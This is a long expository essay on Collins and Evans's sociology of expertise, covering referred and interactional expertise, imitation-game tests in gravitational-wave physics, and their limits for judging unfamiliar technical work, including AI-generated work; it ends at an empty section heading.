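# Referred expertise: judging a field one cannot practise, and the limits of that judgement for AI-generated work

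## What it means to judge a field one does not practise

Referred expertise is expertise learned in one field and applied in another. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, introduced the term in 2002 to help explain how people judge technical work they could not do themselves. Their standard case is the director of a large scientific project. An observatory may need optics, vacuum engineering, electronics and software, and its director has to make technical decisions in all of them, including fields to which he or she has never contributed. Peer reviewers, grant committees and government officials are often in much the same position. Anyone who asks an AI system for a proof or program they could not have written is in that position too.

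An outsider is someone who judges work in a field without being able to do that work. The source field is the one in which the outsider gained expertise, and the target field is the one whose work the outsider must judge.

Specialists do not always think much of outsiders. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) quotes a scientist who worked on detecting gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space produced by violent cosmic events. The scientist complained that after two years the project manager still did not really know what it meant to do that kind of detection. A manager countered that people who are very good in a small laboratory lose their grasp of the whole project as it grows, while others do well by learning what they need from the electronics and computer people. The manager described the technical part of that job as "actually more technical and more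 sophisticated". Each speaker had an interest in the answer, so the exchange settles little, but it raises the question of what could make a manager's decision about a detector better than a guess if the manager cannot build one.

### What the papers leave out

Collins's earliest fieldwork gave him reason to doubt that an outsider can learn a field by reading about it. In a correspondence that he and Mills published in *The New Atlantis*, he recalls following, as a student, scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser, and mostly failing. Those who spent time with someone who had already built a working one could pick up the skill. He compared those who had only the written descriptions to people trying to learn a spoken language from dictionaries and grammar primers.

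The written descriptions lacked tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Native speakers use it when they put the verb in the right place without being able to state the rule. Laser builders use it at the bench, and they cannot write down what they do not notice they know. Speaking is not manual work, yet nobody becomes fluent from a grammar book. This suggests that fields whose whole product is text also rely on tacit knowledge, though they may leave less unsaid than laser building, where so much of the work is manual.

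Tacit knowledge also undermines a second remedy, which is to have somebody repeat the work. The only test of whether an experimenter has the skill is whether the experiment gives the right result. This is not a problem with a laser, because everyone agrees on what a laser should do. But when the right result is itself in dispute, a failed repetition may mean that the original claim was false or that the second experimenter lacked the skill, and the result alone isn't enough to determine which. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. Scientists get round it partly by getting to know each other. Collins describes how Western physicists came to trust a Russian report on sapphire, a candidate material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. On its face the report could have been dubious, but they came to believe it after dealing with the Russians in person.

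### The Periodic Table of Expertises

*Rethinking Expertise* (Collins and Evans, 2007) addresses how much of a field a person can know without practising it. It presents the Periodic Table of Expertises, a classification based on tacit knowledge. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a set of reading notes on the book, describes the table's layout. At the table's core is a ladder of specialist knowledge, and the example of the sapphire mirrors can illustrate each step.

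The lowest level is *beer-mat knowledge*, the sort of fact that fits on a coaster, such as that gravitational waves are ripples in space and physicists look for them with lasers and mirrors. *Expert opinions* (Reisz, 2007), a magazine interview with both authors, describes it as useful only in pub quizzes. It does not let anyone do anything, just as knowing how the bishop moves does not make someone a chess player.

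A good popular book gives the reader *popular understanding*. The reader learns, for example, why a gravitational-wave detector compares light from two long arms, and why the mirrors at the ends must be kept almost still. This can be quite good knowledge when the science is settled, but when it is unsettled it misleads readers into too much certainty, because popular accounts reduce an argument to its conclusion. Collins and Evans call this effect "distance lends enchantment". The scientists closest to a dispute hear every counter-argument and stay unsure, while people further away, including other scientists, become certain sooner.

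*Primary-source knowledge* comes from reading the field's own journals. Our reader has now gone through the papers on sapphire, follows the measurements, and may feel close to being an expert. But specialists accepted some of these results and disbelieved others from the start, and the papers do not show which. Telling them apart takes domain-specific discrimination, which the reader cannot learn from journals alone. It is the ability of a field's members to tell which colleagues and papers deserve attention.

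Collins's group illustrates the danger with the case of Thabo Mbeki, who, as president of South Africa, read some scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and decided to bar the public health service from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children. The scientific mainstream accepted that the drug worked for this purpose, but a few mavericks did not. In an abstract in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Martin Weinel classes Mbeki's knowledge as primary-source knowledge and argues that it gave the mavericks' claims a standing they had not earned, with tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies. The case is imperfect evidence about the limits of reading, however. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) write in *Expertise revisited II* that Mbeki "failed to realise or accept" the consensus, but only failing to realise it is a failing of primary-source knowledge.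 If he knew what the specialists thought and overrode them, his mistake was not due to a lack of better sources.

All three of these levels require only the tacit knowledge that every member of a society has, such as how to read and follow an argument. The next level, *interactional expertise*, is a large step beyond them. It is fluency in a field's technical language, learned through long conversation with its practitioners. Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, talking with them over lunch and coffee, arguing the other side and occasionally making suggestions, one of which they took up. "I can talk it, but I can't do it," he told Reisz. He could talk it well enough to succeed in an imitation game, a test in which judges from a group use only written answers to distinguish a real member from someone pretending to be one.

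The highest level is *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work and add to it. The people who make and hang the mirrors have it. They can also talk about the work, so contributory experts normally have interactional expertise too.

### Expertise about experts

The ladder measures how well a person knows a field, but the director has to judge what other people know and claim. Collins and Evans call expertise used to judge other people's expertise "meta-expertise", and they give it its own part of the table.

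| Part of the table | What belongs there | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge from reading | Beer-mat knowledge, popular understanding, primary-source knowledge | Language and other skills that everyone in a society shares |
| Specialist knowledge from immersion | Interactional expertise, contributory expertise | Tacit knowledge that people pick up among specialists |
| External meta-expertise | Ubiquitous discrimination, local discrimination | Knowledge of people and institutions |
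| Internal meta-expertise | Technical connoisseurship, downward discrimination, referred expertise | Some grasp of the work itself |
| Meta-criteria | Credentials, track record, experience | Outward signs of expertise |

External meta-expertise uses transmuted judgement, which turns a judgement about people (whom to trust) into a judgement about the world (what is true). For example, someone who knows no physics can doubt a nuclear plant's safety figures because its operators have been less than open before. Internal meta-expertise requires some understanding of the subject itself. Referred expertise is internal, and the book, as quoted in the reading notes, defines it as "the indirect application of domain-specific contributory expertise from one domain within another".

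The term "referred expertise" comes from "referred pain", the medical term for pain felt away from its source, as when a back injury causes pain in the leg. Referred expertise is similarly acquired in one field and applied in another.

Collins and Evans introduced the idea of referred expertise in 2002 to explain what project managers know about the sciences they manage. Managers have interactional expertise in those sciences, because they can talk with the specialists, and contributory expertise in management. With only these, a manager would know no more of the science than a sociologist who had visited the laboratory for long enough. Collins and Evans, one of whom was that sociologist, thought this plainly wrong. They proposed that managers also draw on their experience of having done original work in a related science. Someone who has built one difficult instrument knows from experience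 what making a contribution involves, and so has some idea of the difficulties facing people who are building another.

The argument is plausible, but it relies on an intuition about managers and sociologists that a sceptic may not share. The 2002 paper calls it "quite reasonable to expect" that managers with this background would manage "much better" than those without it, but does not present this as a finding. Collins later asked two directors of such projects about it in interviews. The 2002 paper also does not say how closely related the source field has to be, though it warns against stretching the idea. It says that scientists who speak about fields distant from their own nearly always rely on tidy stories about how science works, and deserve no more deference there than other citizens. Collins told Reisz that in the imitation game even the astrophysicists from the lab next door tended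 to be hopeless at passing as gravitational-wave physicists. The game tests how people talk about a field, not how they judge projects, but the result suggests that referred expertise does not extend far without help.

In 2016 Collins, Evans and Weinel distinguished two things that the term "referred expertise" had covered. *Technical referred expertise* is technical knowledge from one field combined with an understanding of the target field, and that understanding requires interactional expertise in the target field. *Referred discrimination* is skill at judging specialists, learned in one field and used in another whose content the judge does not understand.

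### Why heed experts at all

The table came out of a dispute within the social study of science. Collins and Evans divide the history of that field into three waves, which they admit is a gross simplification. In the 1950s and 1960s, first-wave analysts took the authority of science for granted. They assumed that a good scientific training entitled a person to speak with authority in their own field and often in others. From the early 1970s, second-wave sociologists, Collins prominent among them, watched scientists at work and found that disputes are settled not by experiments and observations alone but also with the help of trust, reputation and sometimes politics.

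That left open why anyone should value scientists' advice more than other people's if scientists have no special access to the truth. Second-wave scholars could answer that "expert" is a label given to whoever wins the argument, but governments have to decide before the argument is over. The 2002 paper proposed a third wave, in which scholars would ask who has expertise instead of who has the truth. It treats expertise as something real that people gain through experience among others who have it. Experts can be wrong and can disagree, but they know what they are talking about, and that is reason enough to prefer their judgement on technical matters.

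Before Collins and Evans, sociologists had made a strong case for letting more people into technical decisions. Their favourite example was Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, but government scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans thought the farmers were a second small group of specialists who had no certificates, and that many readers were wrong to take the study as showing that ordinary people have scientific expertise. They argued that without some limit on who counts as a specialist, nothing stops the right to take part in technical decisions from spreading to everybody, which they call the problem of extension.

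Collins and Evans define experts by their relevant experience, which includes the farmers and excludes most scientists. This criterion alone would not exclude an astrologer, who may have decades of experience and a skill that no layperson could fake. Collins and Evans exclude astrology because of its content, but admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about how to make that choice, and rely on a preference for the kind of society in which specialists settle esoteric questions. Their theory therefore helps an outsider find the experts within a field, but gives very little help in deciding whether the field should have recognised experts.

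### Technical and political phases

To keep expertise and democratic rights apart, Collins and Evans divide a public decision about technology into a technical phase, which concerns what is the case, and a political phase, which concerns what people want and will put up with. The two phases can run at the same time. In the political phase, anyone with a stake may take part, either in person or through a vote, a survey or a solicitor. In the technical phase, people take part on merit and must do so in person, because they cannot transfer their skill to a representative. Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. Much of the stake in the outcome would have passed to the financiers, but all the expertise would have stayed with the farmers.

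Collins and Evans base their argument for keeping the inexpert out of the technical phase on two crashes staged in 1984. In July, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board ran a train at high speed into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said on television that anyone not convinced by this never would be. In December, two American agencies crashed an airliner filled with a kerosene meant to make fires less likely. The airliner burned, and the newspapers called the fuel a failure. Other experts disputed both of these seemingly obvious conclusions. The organisers of the train crash had removed the rails beyond the point of impact, which could have pierced the flask, and the wheels of the flask's wagon, which could have dug into the ground and made the blow worse. The aircraft had hit harder than planned, a steel pylon had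 gone into an engine, and some passengers could have escaped the fire. Viewers saw the crashes but not the details they needed to interpret them. They still had some ability to judge, since by Collins and Evans's own account many seem to have found the chairman unconvincing.

In replies published in the same journal as the paper, Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, and Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave*, objected that sorting people by their ability to answer a question takes the question for granted. Somebody has to decide whether a dispute about modified crops, say, is about effects on rats' stomachs or about who will own the seed, and experts have no special right to make that decision alone. In the subtitle, Wynne attacks "the hegemony of propositionalism", the habit of treating a public issue as a set of factual statements to be judged true or false.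 Jasanoff also discusses framing in *Technologies of Humility*, as one of four matters on which governments should take stock of what they do not know, and in a later piece for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences calls for "more inclusive processes for framing policy questions".

Collins and Evans answered in the same issue, in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003), and the 2016 paper sets out their side's current position. Collins and colleagues concede that *political framing* is open to the public. This is the work of deciding what a problem is about and which concerns come first, and they quote with approval Wynne's reply that the proper participants are "in principle every democratic citizen". They also accept that citizens and ministers may disregard the experts' answer, so long as they do not misreport it. They reserve for experts *technical formulation*, the decision about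 which kinds of expertise the problem calls for once politics has framed it. In Cumbria the scientists formulated the problem as one of radioactive isotopes in soil and vegetation, which left no room for farmers. Had they formulated it as the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, the farmers would have been included. Collins and colleagues count the scientists' choice as a technical mistake, not a political act.

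The reply meets the objection when the two kinds of decision can be clearly separated, but sometimes they cannot. Collins and colleagues grant that it sometimes takes determined political action to make scientists reformulate a problem, as it did when AIDS activists in the United States forced their way into the design of drug trials. They also concede that neither lay people nor scientists can be relied on to judge which experts a problem needs. Lay campaigners have backed a useless battery additive and a sham cancer cure, and the scientists in Cumbria overlooked the farmers. Collins and colleagues propose a panel of practitioners from the field and social scientists who understand how expertise works. They call it the Owls because owls can turn their heads to look both ways. However, whoever appoints the panel would most likely be an outsider too.

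## Understanding a field through its language alone

Technical referred expertise requires fluency in the target field, so it matters whether people can understand the field well enough through talk alone to judge work they have never done. A long tradition in philosophy holds that they cannot, because people come to understand a practice by taking part in it. Collins agrees that a group must take part in a practice to understand it, but thinks an individual can learn to understand it through talk alone.

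### The separation principle

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this idea the separation principle. A group builds its understanding of the world from its practices and its language. Nobody would have a language for tennis if nobody played tennis. But once the players have that language, someone can learn it by talking with them and come to understand the game without ever holding a racket. This person still cannot play, and Collins and Evans claim only that the person's understanding of playing can be as good as the players' own for making technical judgements.

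Collins first made the point using Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins took the reason to be that a talking lion would have grown up among lions, whose knees do not bend like ours and who have no use for chairs. A lion cub that could hold a conversation and was raised among people would learn to talk about chairs as people do, despite its legs. Collins uses "language" to mean a way of talking that is itself full of tacit knowledge, not just words and grammar.

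Collins's best argument for the principle rests on how scientists divide their work. Nobody practises the whole of gravitational-wave physics. A newcomer learns one or two narrow specialties, such as designing mirror suspensions, and has to understand the others by talking to the people who do them. Collins concludes in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016) that an outsider who practises none of the specialties is not much worse off than a newcomer who practises one.

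The difference between practising one specialty and practising none may be larger than he allows. The idea of referred expertise assumes that having built one difficult instrument helps a manager understand people who are building another. If so, designing mirrors presumably helps the mirror designer understand the laser specialist too. A visiting sociologist has no comparable experience.

### Madeleine and the body

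The separation principle leaves open how fluent a person can become without practising. In their bolder strong interactional hypothesis, Collins and Evans propose that someone who has learned a field's language through conversation alone can, in principle, become as fluent as a full practitioner, so that no test using only language could tell the two apart. They offer this as what the philosopher Karl Popper called a bold conjecture, a claim worth making because people can try to refute it, and they admit that they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people.

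Their first evidence was the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She was almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent in speech. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used her case against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies that could move around and experience the world. Collins sided with Lenat about Madeleine but agreed with Dreyfus that computers could not be intelligent, in his view because nobody could bring a computer up in a society.

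Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and could work out a good deal from that. According to a summary in Cardiff University's list of publications, Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Lima later took the argument further, pointing out that people fed, washed and carried Madeleine, and that she had a part to play as a daughter and a friend. In their response, *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accepted for the sake of argument that she had far more than a minimal body, but asked what would then stop her from extending her experience, through conversation, to things she could not do.

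This is a retreat from the idea that a person needs hardly any body to understand a practice, but it does little damage to Collins and Evans's argument here, because the outsiders who judge technical work have bodies and have used them in many ways. They need to know whether conversation can build on what they have done to give them an understanding of what they have not. Madeleine's case cannot settle that, and Collins and Evans themselves call Sacks's account unreliable for the purpose because he was writing about something else. They have also accepted one limit on the hypothesis. Some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops, so Collins now suggests confining claims about interactional expertise to people who lost the chance to take part in a practice early in life, and not at birth.

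### Colour, pitch and sight

From 2004 the Cardiff group tested the idea with imitation games, which Alan Turing had adapted for his test of computers. A judge questions a real member of the target group, who answers naturally, and a pretender, then has to say which is which. If people gain interactional expertise through conversation, the best pretenders should be those who have spent the most time talking with the target group.

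The group's 2006 experiments used two conditions for which this idea predicts opposite results. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who see colour and talk about it. Most people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, have hardly talked to anyone who has it, because it is so rare. As the group expected, judges could not tell colour-blind people from those who saw colour, but people without perfect pitch could not pass as having it. The second result rules out the possibility that pretending is simply easy, although only small numbers took part.

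The group then compared blind people pretending to be sighted with sighted people pretending to be blind. The blind did far better, by 86 per cent to 13 per cent. One sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. A blind participant answered that players are rarely in line with the court markings, and that even a line judge could not see a gap of one millimetre. The judges had instructions to ask only about adult life. The blind participants had lost their sight in their early years, so they had some experience of seeing but probably none of watching tennis.

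Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans who co-wrote the 2006 paper, came to think that these games measure the judges more than the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know that people who see colour misunderstand how the colour-blind read traffic lights, so they can ask about this to catch a pretender. Judges from the majority have less practice at seeing themselves from outside, and may not know what to ask. Collins and Evans replied that the colour-blind judge's knowledge is itself interactional expertise, and that a pretender facing a poor judge must still give plausible answers. Collins and Evans now accept that all three players affect the result. The figure of 86 per cent is therefore a weaker measure of what blind people understand about sight, since some of it may be due to sighted judges asking easy questions.

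Other evidence does not depend on the judge in this way. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports work by Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, who compared several kinds of knowledge about colour in 19 sighted people and 20 people blind from birth. The blind participants had a rich understanding of colour, which Kim and colleagues attribute to language alone. This is independent support for the separation principle from people whom Collins's own restriction would exclude. However, everyone talks about colour from childhood, while a manager or reviewer has a few years at most to learn a technical field's language from a few dozen people.

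### Seven questions on gravitational waves

Collins took the test himself in gravitational-wave physics, the field he had been studying. A physicist in the field wrote seven technical questions and emailed them, through a go-between who hid everyone's identity, to Collins and to a second physicist in the field. The organisers sent both sets of answers to nine more gravitational-wave physicists, who knew that one set was by Collins and had to say which. Seven said they could not tell, and the other two chose Collins as the real physicist.

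Some accounts overstated this result. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a Phys.org news report, opened by saying that Collins had "fooled a panel of physicist judges" into believing he was an experienced gravitational-wave physicist. Only two of the nine judges believed that, and two people guessing at random would both have picked Collins one time in four. The more useful result is that the other seven could not tell which of the two sets of answers was the sociologist's, although they knew one of them was. Collins also objects to any suggestion of a hoax, since he was answering as well as he could from what he understood.

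The organisers banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised a player's doctorate and what he wore. Before the judges saw the answers, the organisers edited out obvious signs of style, and they had the judges concentrate on substance. Most of this is fair, because the test was meant to measure understanding, not biography. The ban on mathematics is harder to accept in a field that uses so much of it. Collins defended himself in a later paper, whose abstract is also in Cardiff University's list. He gathered stories of physicists who do little mathematics, read a passage of physics both with and without following the equations, and asked physicists how closely they had followed the mathematics in the last paper they read. He concluded that mathematics is central to physics but that not every physicist has to be good at it. That may well be so, but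 physicists who skip the equations are trusting that someone else has followed them.

### Eight more questions

By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year and suspected that his expertise was fading. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes a larger test he ran to find out. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, wrote eight new questions. One was whether analysts could separate the signals from two identical pairs of neutron stars that merged a second apart, and another was which sources of noise a proposed detector called the Einstein Telescope would reduce by being underground and very cold.

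This time, Collins and three comparison groups answered the questions: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work on the field. Markers scored the 72 answers in random order, giving each between one point ("does not know GW physics") and four ("knows GW physics"), so the highest possible total was 32.

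| Who answered | Marked by 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

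The specialists rated Collins close to the gravitational-wave physicists and well above everyone else. The astronomers did poorly, as astrophysicists had in earlier games, averaging 2.4 points an answer, not far above "unconvincing". The highest-scoring astronomer had attended seminars on gravitational waves, read papers for review and policy committees, and worked on noise and sensitivity in their own field.

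The columns also show how well different markers judged the answers, which is closer to an outsider's real problem than answering is. The two social scientists who knew nothing special about the field gave all four groups nearly the same marks, and every answer sounded to them like an expert's. But the two who knew Collins's work put the groups in almost the same order as the specialists did, even though people with their background had written the weakest answers. People may be able to recognise a good answer well before they can produce one. This is only a hint, since there were just two markers in each group, and it does not hold for physicists in general. When Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers, one gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, while the other's marks were close to random.

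The most instructive mistake is in Collins's own column. He gave himself 28 and the specialists 23, partly because he was sure that they had the Einstein Telescope question wrong. He believed that the main reason for building underground was to escape changes in gravity as wind altered the density of the air above the mirrors, and that a shallow tunnel would be enough. After many inquiries, he learned that physicists had accepted this view ten years earlier but had since found the effect to be small. They had come to worry instead about tiny ripples that seismic noise sends through the ground, which a detector has to be much deeper to avoid. He says a short conversation would have corrected him, but he did not know that he needed one.

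### The argument with Barry Barish

Nobody argues back in an imitation game, so Collins faced a harder test in 2000, when he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. LIGO was building detectors with 4-kilometre arms, at a cost of about $100 million, and had a prototype with 40-metre arms. Collins argued the case of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist who thought the project did not yet understand the noise in the prototype well enough to build the large machines with confidence.

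Barish answered with a scaling argument. The prototype could already detect a movement of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. A gravitational wave stretches an arm in proportion to its length, and LIGO's arms would be a hundred times as long as the prototype's. If the noise stayed at the prototype's level, the extra length alone would bring the sensitivity to the design figure of 10⁻²¹. Barish said there might be an unexplained factor of two in the noise, but nothing like a factor of twenty, and he described the rest as "what I call engineering".

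The argument looks decisive. When Collins later annotated the transcript, he challenged his readers at this point to work out what he could say next. If they couldn't, he told them, they had less interactional expertise than he did, however well they felt they had followed his explanations.

Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, which sends light back into the instrument so that more builds up inside. Barish said that it had not. Collins then asked why LIGO would need power recycling if it needed only extra length. Barish explained that the larger machine needed more light. Photons arrive at random, and this variation, called shot noise, matters less when there are more of them. So LIGO would be longer than the prototype and would also run in a configuration that nobody had fully explored. Collins asked whether some sources of noise could depend on the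 configuration. "Of course," said Barish. Collins then asked whether power recycling could introduce noise that was missing from Barish's curve.

Barish agreed that it could, but said that such noise would be technical rather than fundamental. It would come from how well the builders bounce the light around, and they could remove it by hard and boring work. Collins replied that Barish's predecessor, Robbie Vogt, had said that unexpected noise appeared whenever anyone changed the configuration. Barish called that technical noise too.

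Collins had found the assumption behind the scaling argument, that the two machines worked in the same way. This is a real achievement for someone who cannot do the calculations, and someone who had only read a popular book would not have managed it, though his case came from Spero and one of his best points from Vogt. The argument then depended on whether hard work would remove whatever noise turned up. People who have spent years removing noise from such instruments have some basis for estimating this, but Collins could only report that they disagreed.

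Collins did not think that his performance gave him any right to a say in the decision. He based this on roles rather than knowledge. Barish had to act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it. Barish and his colleagues had already decided which uncertainties they could live with, as anyone who has to act must do. Collins was there to analyse them, and in his words, "nothing turns on what I think". He argued that in an esoteric science, such decisions belong to the scientists at the centre of the field.

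He allowed a possible exception for science that affects the public. If a strong flux of gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines, a fluent outsider might deserve more of a hearing, because he could point to doubts that the specialists had stopped mentioning. Collins and Evans would still not expect the physicists to change their minds about whether they had detected such a flux. But the physicists might tell officials that the remaining doubt, though too small to justify more research for the sake of physics, was large enough to justify caution where lives were at risk.

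### How much immersion is enough

Collins spent about ten years in intense contact with his physicists. If that is the standard, very few people will ever meet it, and Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy proposed in 2014 to lower it. They also thought the imitation game set an impossibly high standard. They wanted to return to the 2002 definition, under which an interactional expert is someone who can "interact interestingly" with practitioners. They argued that a broader concept would bring more kinds of knowledge into science and make technical decisions more democratic. *Interactional Expertise*, from the University of Waterloo's CoLab, makes a similar case for the concept as a way to legitimise relevant knowledge held by people whom others would not see as experts.

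On the last point Collins and Evans largely agree. They say they never required people to pass a game to count as having interactional expertise, and that most of their games compare groups rather than certify individuals. But they reject the broader definition. They wrote the 2002 wording to persuade sociologists to take expertise seriously, and it described what a sociologist needs to study a science, which is less than anyone needs to contribute to one. A looser standard, which they call "interactional expertise lite", would admit people who merely feel strongly about a subject. Their example is the parents who became convinced that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their children's autism. The parents had a large stake and vivid experience, but they had not talked with the researchers enough to know which papers the field had good reason to ignore.

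Plaisance and Kennedy require experts of this sort to know the key concepts, speak the language and understand the community. Collins and Evans reply that many campaigners wrongly believe they meet that description, so somebody needs a way to tell who does. The reply is fair, but it also applies to their own concept. Collins and Evans also point out that citizens who improve technical decisions usually do so by bringing their own practical expertise, as the Cumbrian farmers did. If so, most of what Plaisance and Kennedy want would not require changing the definition.

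Mads Goddiksen, also in 2014, questioned whether the learner must spend time among practising researchers. Students pick up much of a science's language in classrooms, often from teaching assistants, and Goddiksen saw no reason in principle why a basic interactional expertise could not come from the field's publications alone. Goddiksen also distinguished interactional expertise from "imitational expertise", the ability to give answers that a judge cannot tell from an expert's. On this view, someone might have either without the other.

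Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015) replied in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* by distinguishing three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge people could put into words but happen not to, such as the trick that solves a textbook problem. A student can get it from a classmate or by persistence. The second is bodily skill, which comes with practice. The third belongs to the group and includes its sense of which questions are worth asking and which papers are out of date. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte argue that people can learn this third kind only by living in the group, not from classes or journals.

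Part of this reply is a matter of definition, since Reyes-Galindo and Duarte call immersion an essential part of what interactional expertise means, and no evidence could then show that somebody had acquired it from books. The eight-question test gives better support, because the astronomers had the seminars, the papers and a long scientific education and still wrote unconvincing answers. The reply does less to rule out imitational expertise, because a judge who reads only written answers has to infer the understanding behind them. That inference is safe for a sociologist who has spent ten years among physicists, but less safe for a language model that produces fluent text in every field's language.

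Ribeiro has the opposite doubt, and thinks that conversation alone may never be enough. He studied Japanese-Portuguese interpreters who helped a steel company in Japan pass its technology to one in Brazil over more than thirty years. They were fluent in steel-making, but they had also spent their working lives close to the furnaces. He and Lima argued that the kind of immersion people have determines what they understand, and that there was "not a single example" of anyone gaining interactional expertise purely by talking; Collins himself had visited every detector he wrote about.

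Collins and Evans answer that being near the work speeds up learning but is not necessary. They cite the blind participants as the closest to a pure case of learning through language alone, and they doubt that visits teach much physics. A visitor to LIGO sees long concrete covers, insulated tubes and screens that Collins mostly cannot read.

Collins did learn something from one visit, to TAMA, a smaller detector in Tokyo. Many people blamed its unexplained noise on light scattered from the inside of the beam tube, but his host told him this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube did not affect the output. Collins later met Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, who believed the scattered-light explanation until Collins described the experiment to him. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, but Sanders certainly had not, and the description was enough to change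 his mind. This is good evidence that a practitioner can learn a physical fact through talk. However, Sanders had long experience of such instruments to help him understand what he heard, so he is not a pure case of learning through language either.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Collins and Evans defend a claim about what is possible in principle, and admit that it is very hard to test, because someone may fail a game for lack of enough conversation or pass it by having learned from more than conversation. Ribeiro's claim is about how people actually learn, and the evidence favours him on that. An outsider who wants to judge a field should visit the laboratory if possible, whether or not the strong hypothesis is true.

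### Testing a claim to fluency

Since few people will ever sit a real imitation game, Collins and Evans suggest four questions to put to anyone who claims interactional expertise:

1. Could the person pass an imitation game, or at least an imaginary one under ideal conditions? If not, would the likely failures undermine the work that depends on the claim?
2. How much time has the person spent in conversation with the scientists at the centre of the field?
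3. Does the person's definition of interactional expertise ever keep anyone out, and what would it imply in the vaccine dispute?
4. Does the person know, without a formal explanation, which of the field's publications are credible?

The second question is the easiest for others to check, although people can spend years near a field and learn little. The imaginary game relies on people's opinion of their own understanding, and Collins warned that a clear explanation makes readers feel they understand more than they do. The fourth question is probably the most searching, but only a member of the field can judge the answer. Outsiders could use these questions to become more modest about their own fluency, but would find it harder to use them to check someone else's.

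### Fluent answers and new mistakes

Collins claims that interactional expertise lets people make sound technical judgements, and he points to the committees that decide the future of big projects. In the ones he watched, including some at the US National Science Foundation, nobody did a calculation or an experiment. Members talked, and at most they reported the results of earlier calculations and experiments. Their judgement was therefore only as good as that earlier work.

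The questions in both gravitational-wave tests covered matters on which specialists already had views, and the markers compared the answers with their own knowledge. A high score shows that a person can explain the field's present understanding about as well as its members can. Neither test measured whether that person could find a mistake in a new result before anyone else had pointed it out, as a reviewer must. The mistake may well be in the mathematics that the organisers left out of the first test.

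The little evidence on this harder task is not encouraging, and it all comes from one man, Collins. He marked correct answers as wrong because he had not kept up with the field. He also once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis himself, which led to another heated argument with the physicists. He now calls the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, who support him, report his view that someone like him would be more likely than a half-trained physics student to recognise a relevant problem, "though perhaps not a relevant solution". That fits his argument with Barish, in which he asked a very good question but could not judge the answer. A direct test would be to give fluent outsiders new manuscripts, some with errors that specialists had planted, and count how many of the errors they found.

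## Using technical knowledge from a neighbouring field

Barry Barish, with whom Collins argued about noise, was also a newcomer to gravitational-wave detection. He came to LIGO from particle physics in 1994, as did Gary Sanders, whom he brought in as project manager. Like Collins, they had to learn about the detectors from the people who built them, but they had spent their careers building other experiments. If referred expertise is useful, that experience should have helped them make better decisions about LIGO than an equally fluent sociologist would have made.

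### Directors who have never done the science

In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) examine how directors of scientific projects make technical decisions about sciences they have never practised, when the scientists who do practise them must accept and respect those decisions. They draw on interviews with two directors, and their examples are LIGO and the Thirty Meter Telescope, a giant observatory then being planned. They conclude that directors do this by combining interactional expertise with referred expertise, and suggest that the same may be true of managers in general.

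An appendix, written with Jeff Shrager, compares referred expertise with contributory expertise. The same knowledge can be either. Barish's knowledge of how to build particle detectors was contributory expertise while he was building them. It became referred expertise at LIGO, where he used it to decide what other people should build.

Collins and Evans later wrote that they were unsure whether such managers have only fluency or are contributory experts using referred expertise, and that the difference did not seem to matter very much. It matters a good deal to anyone choosing a director, because if fluency is not enough, the director needs to have practised some science, and the person choosing needs to know which science.

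Two interviews cannot settle this, because directors can describe the experience they drew on but not how they would have managed without it. Sanders was also not a neutral co-author, since he had managed LIGO and later managed the telescope project. A comparison with directors who have never practised a science would help, but very few exist. Eggleton (2018) notes in a study of leadership at the Large Hadron Collider that the managers of the largest science projects generally come from within the discipline.

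### Choosing a laser

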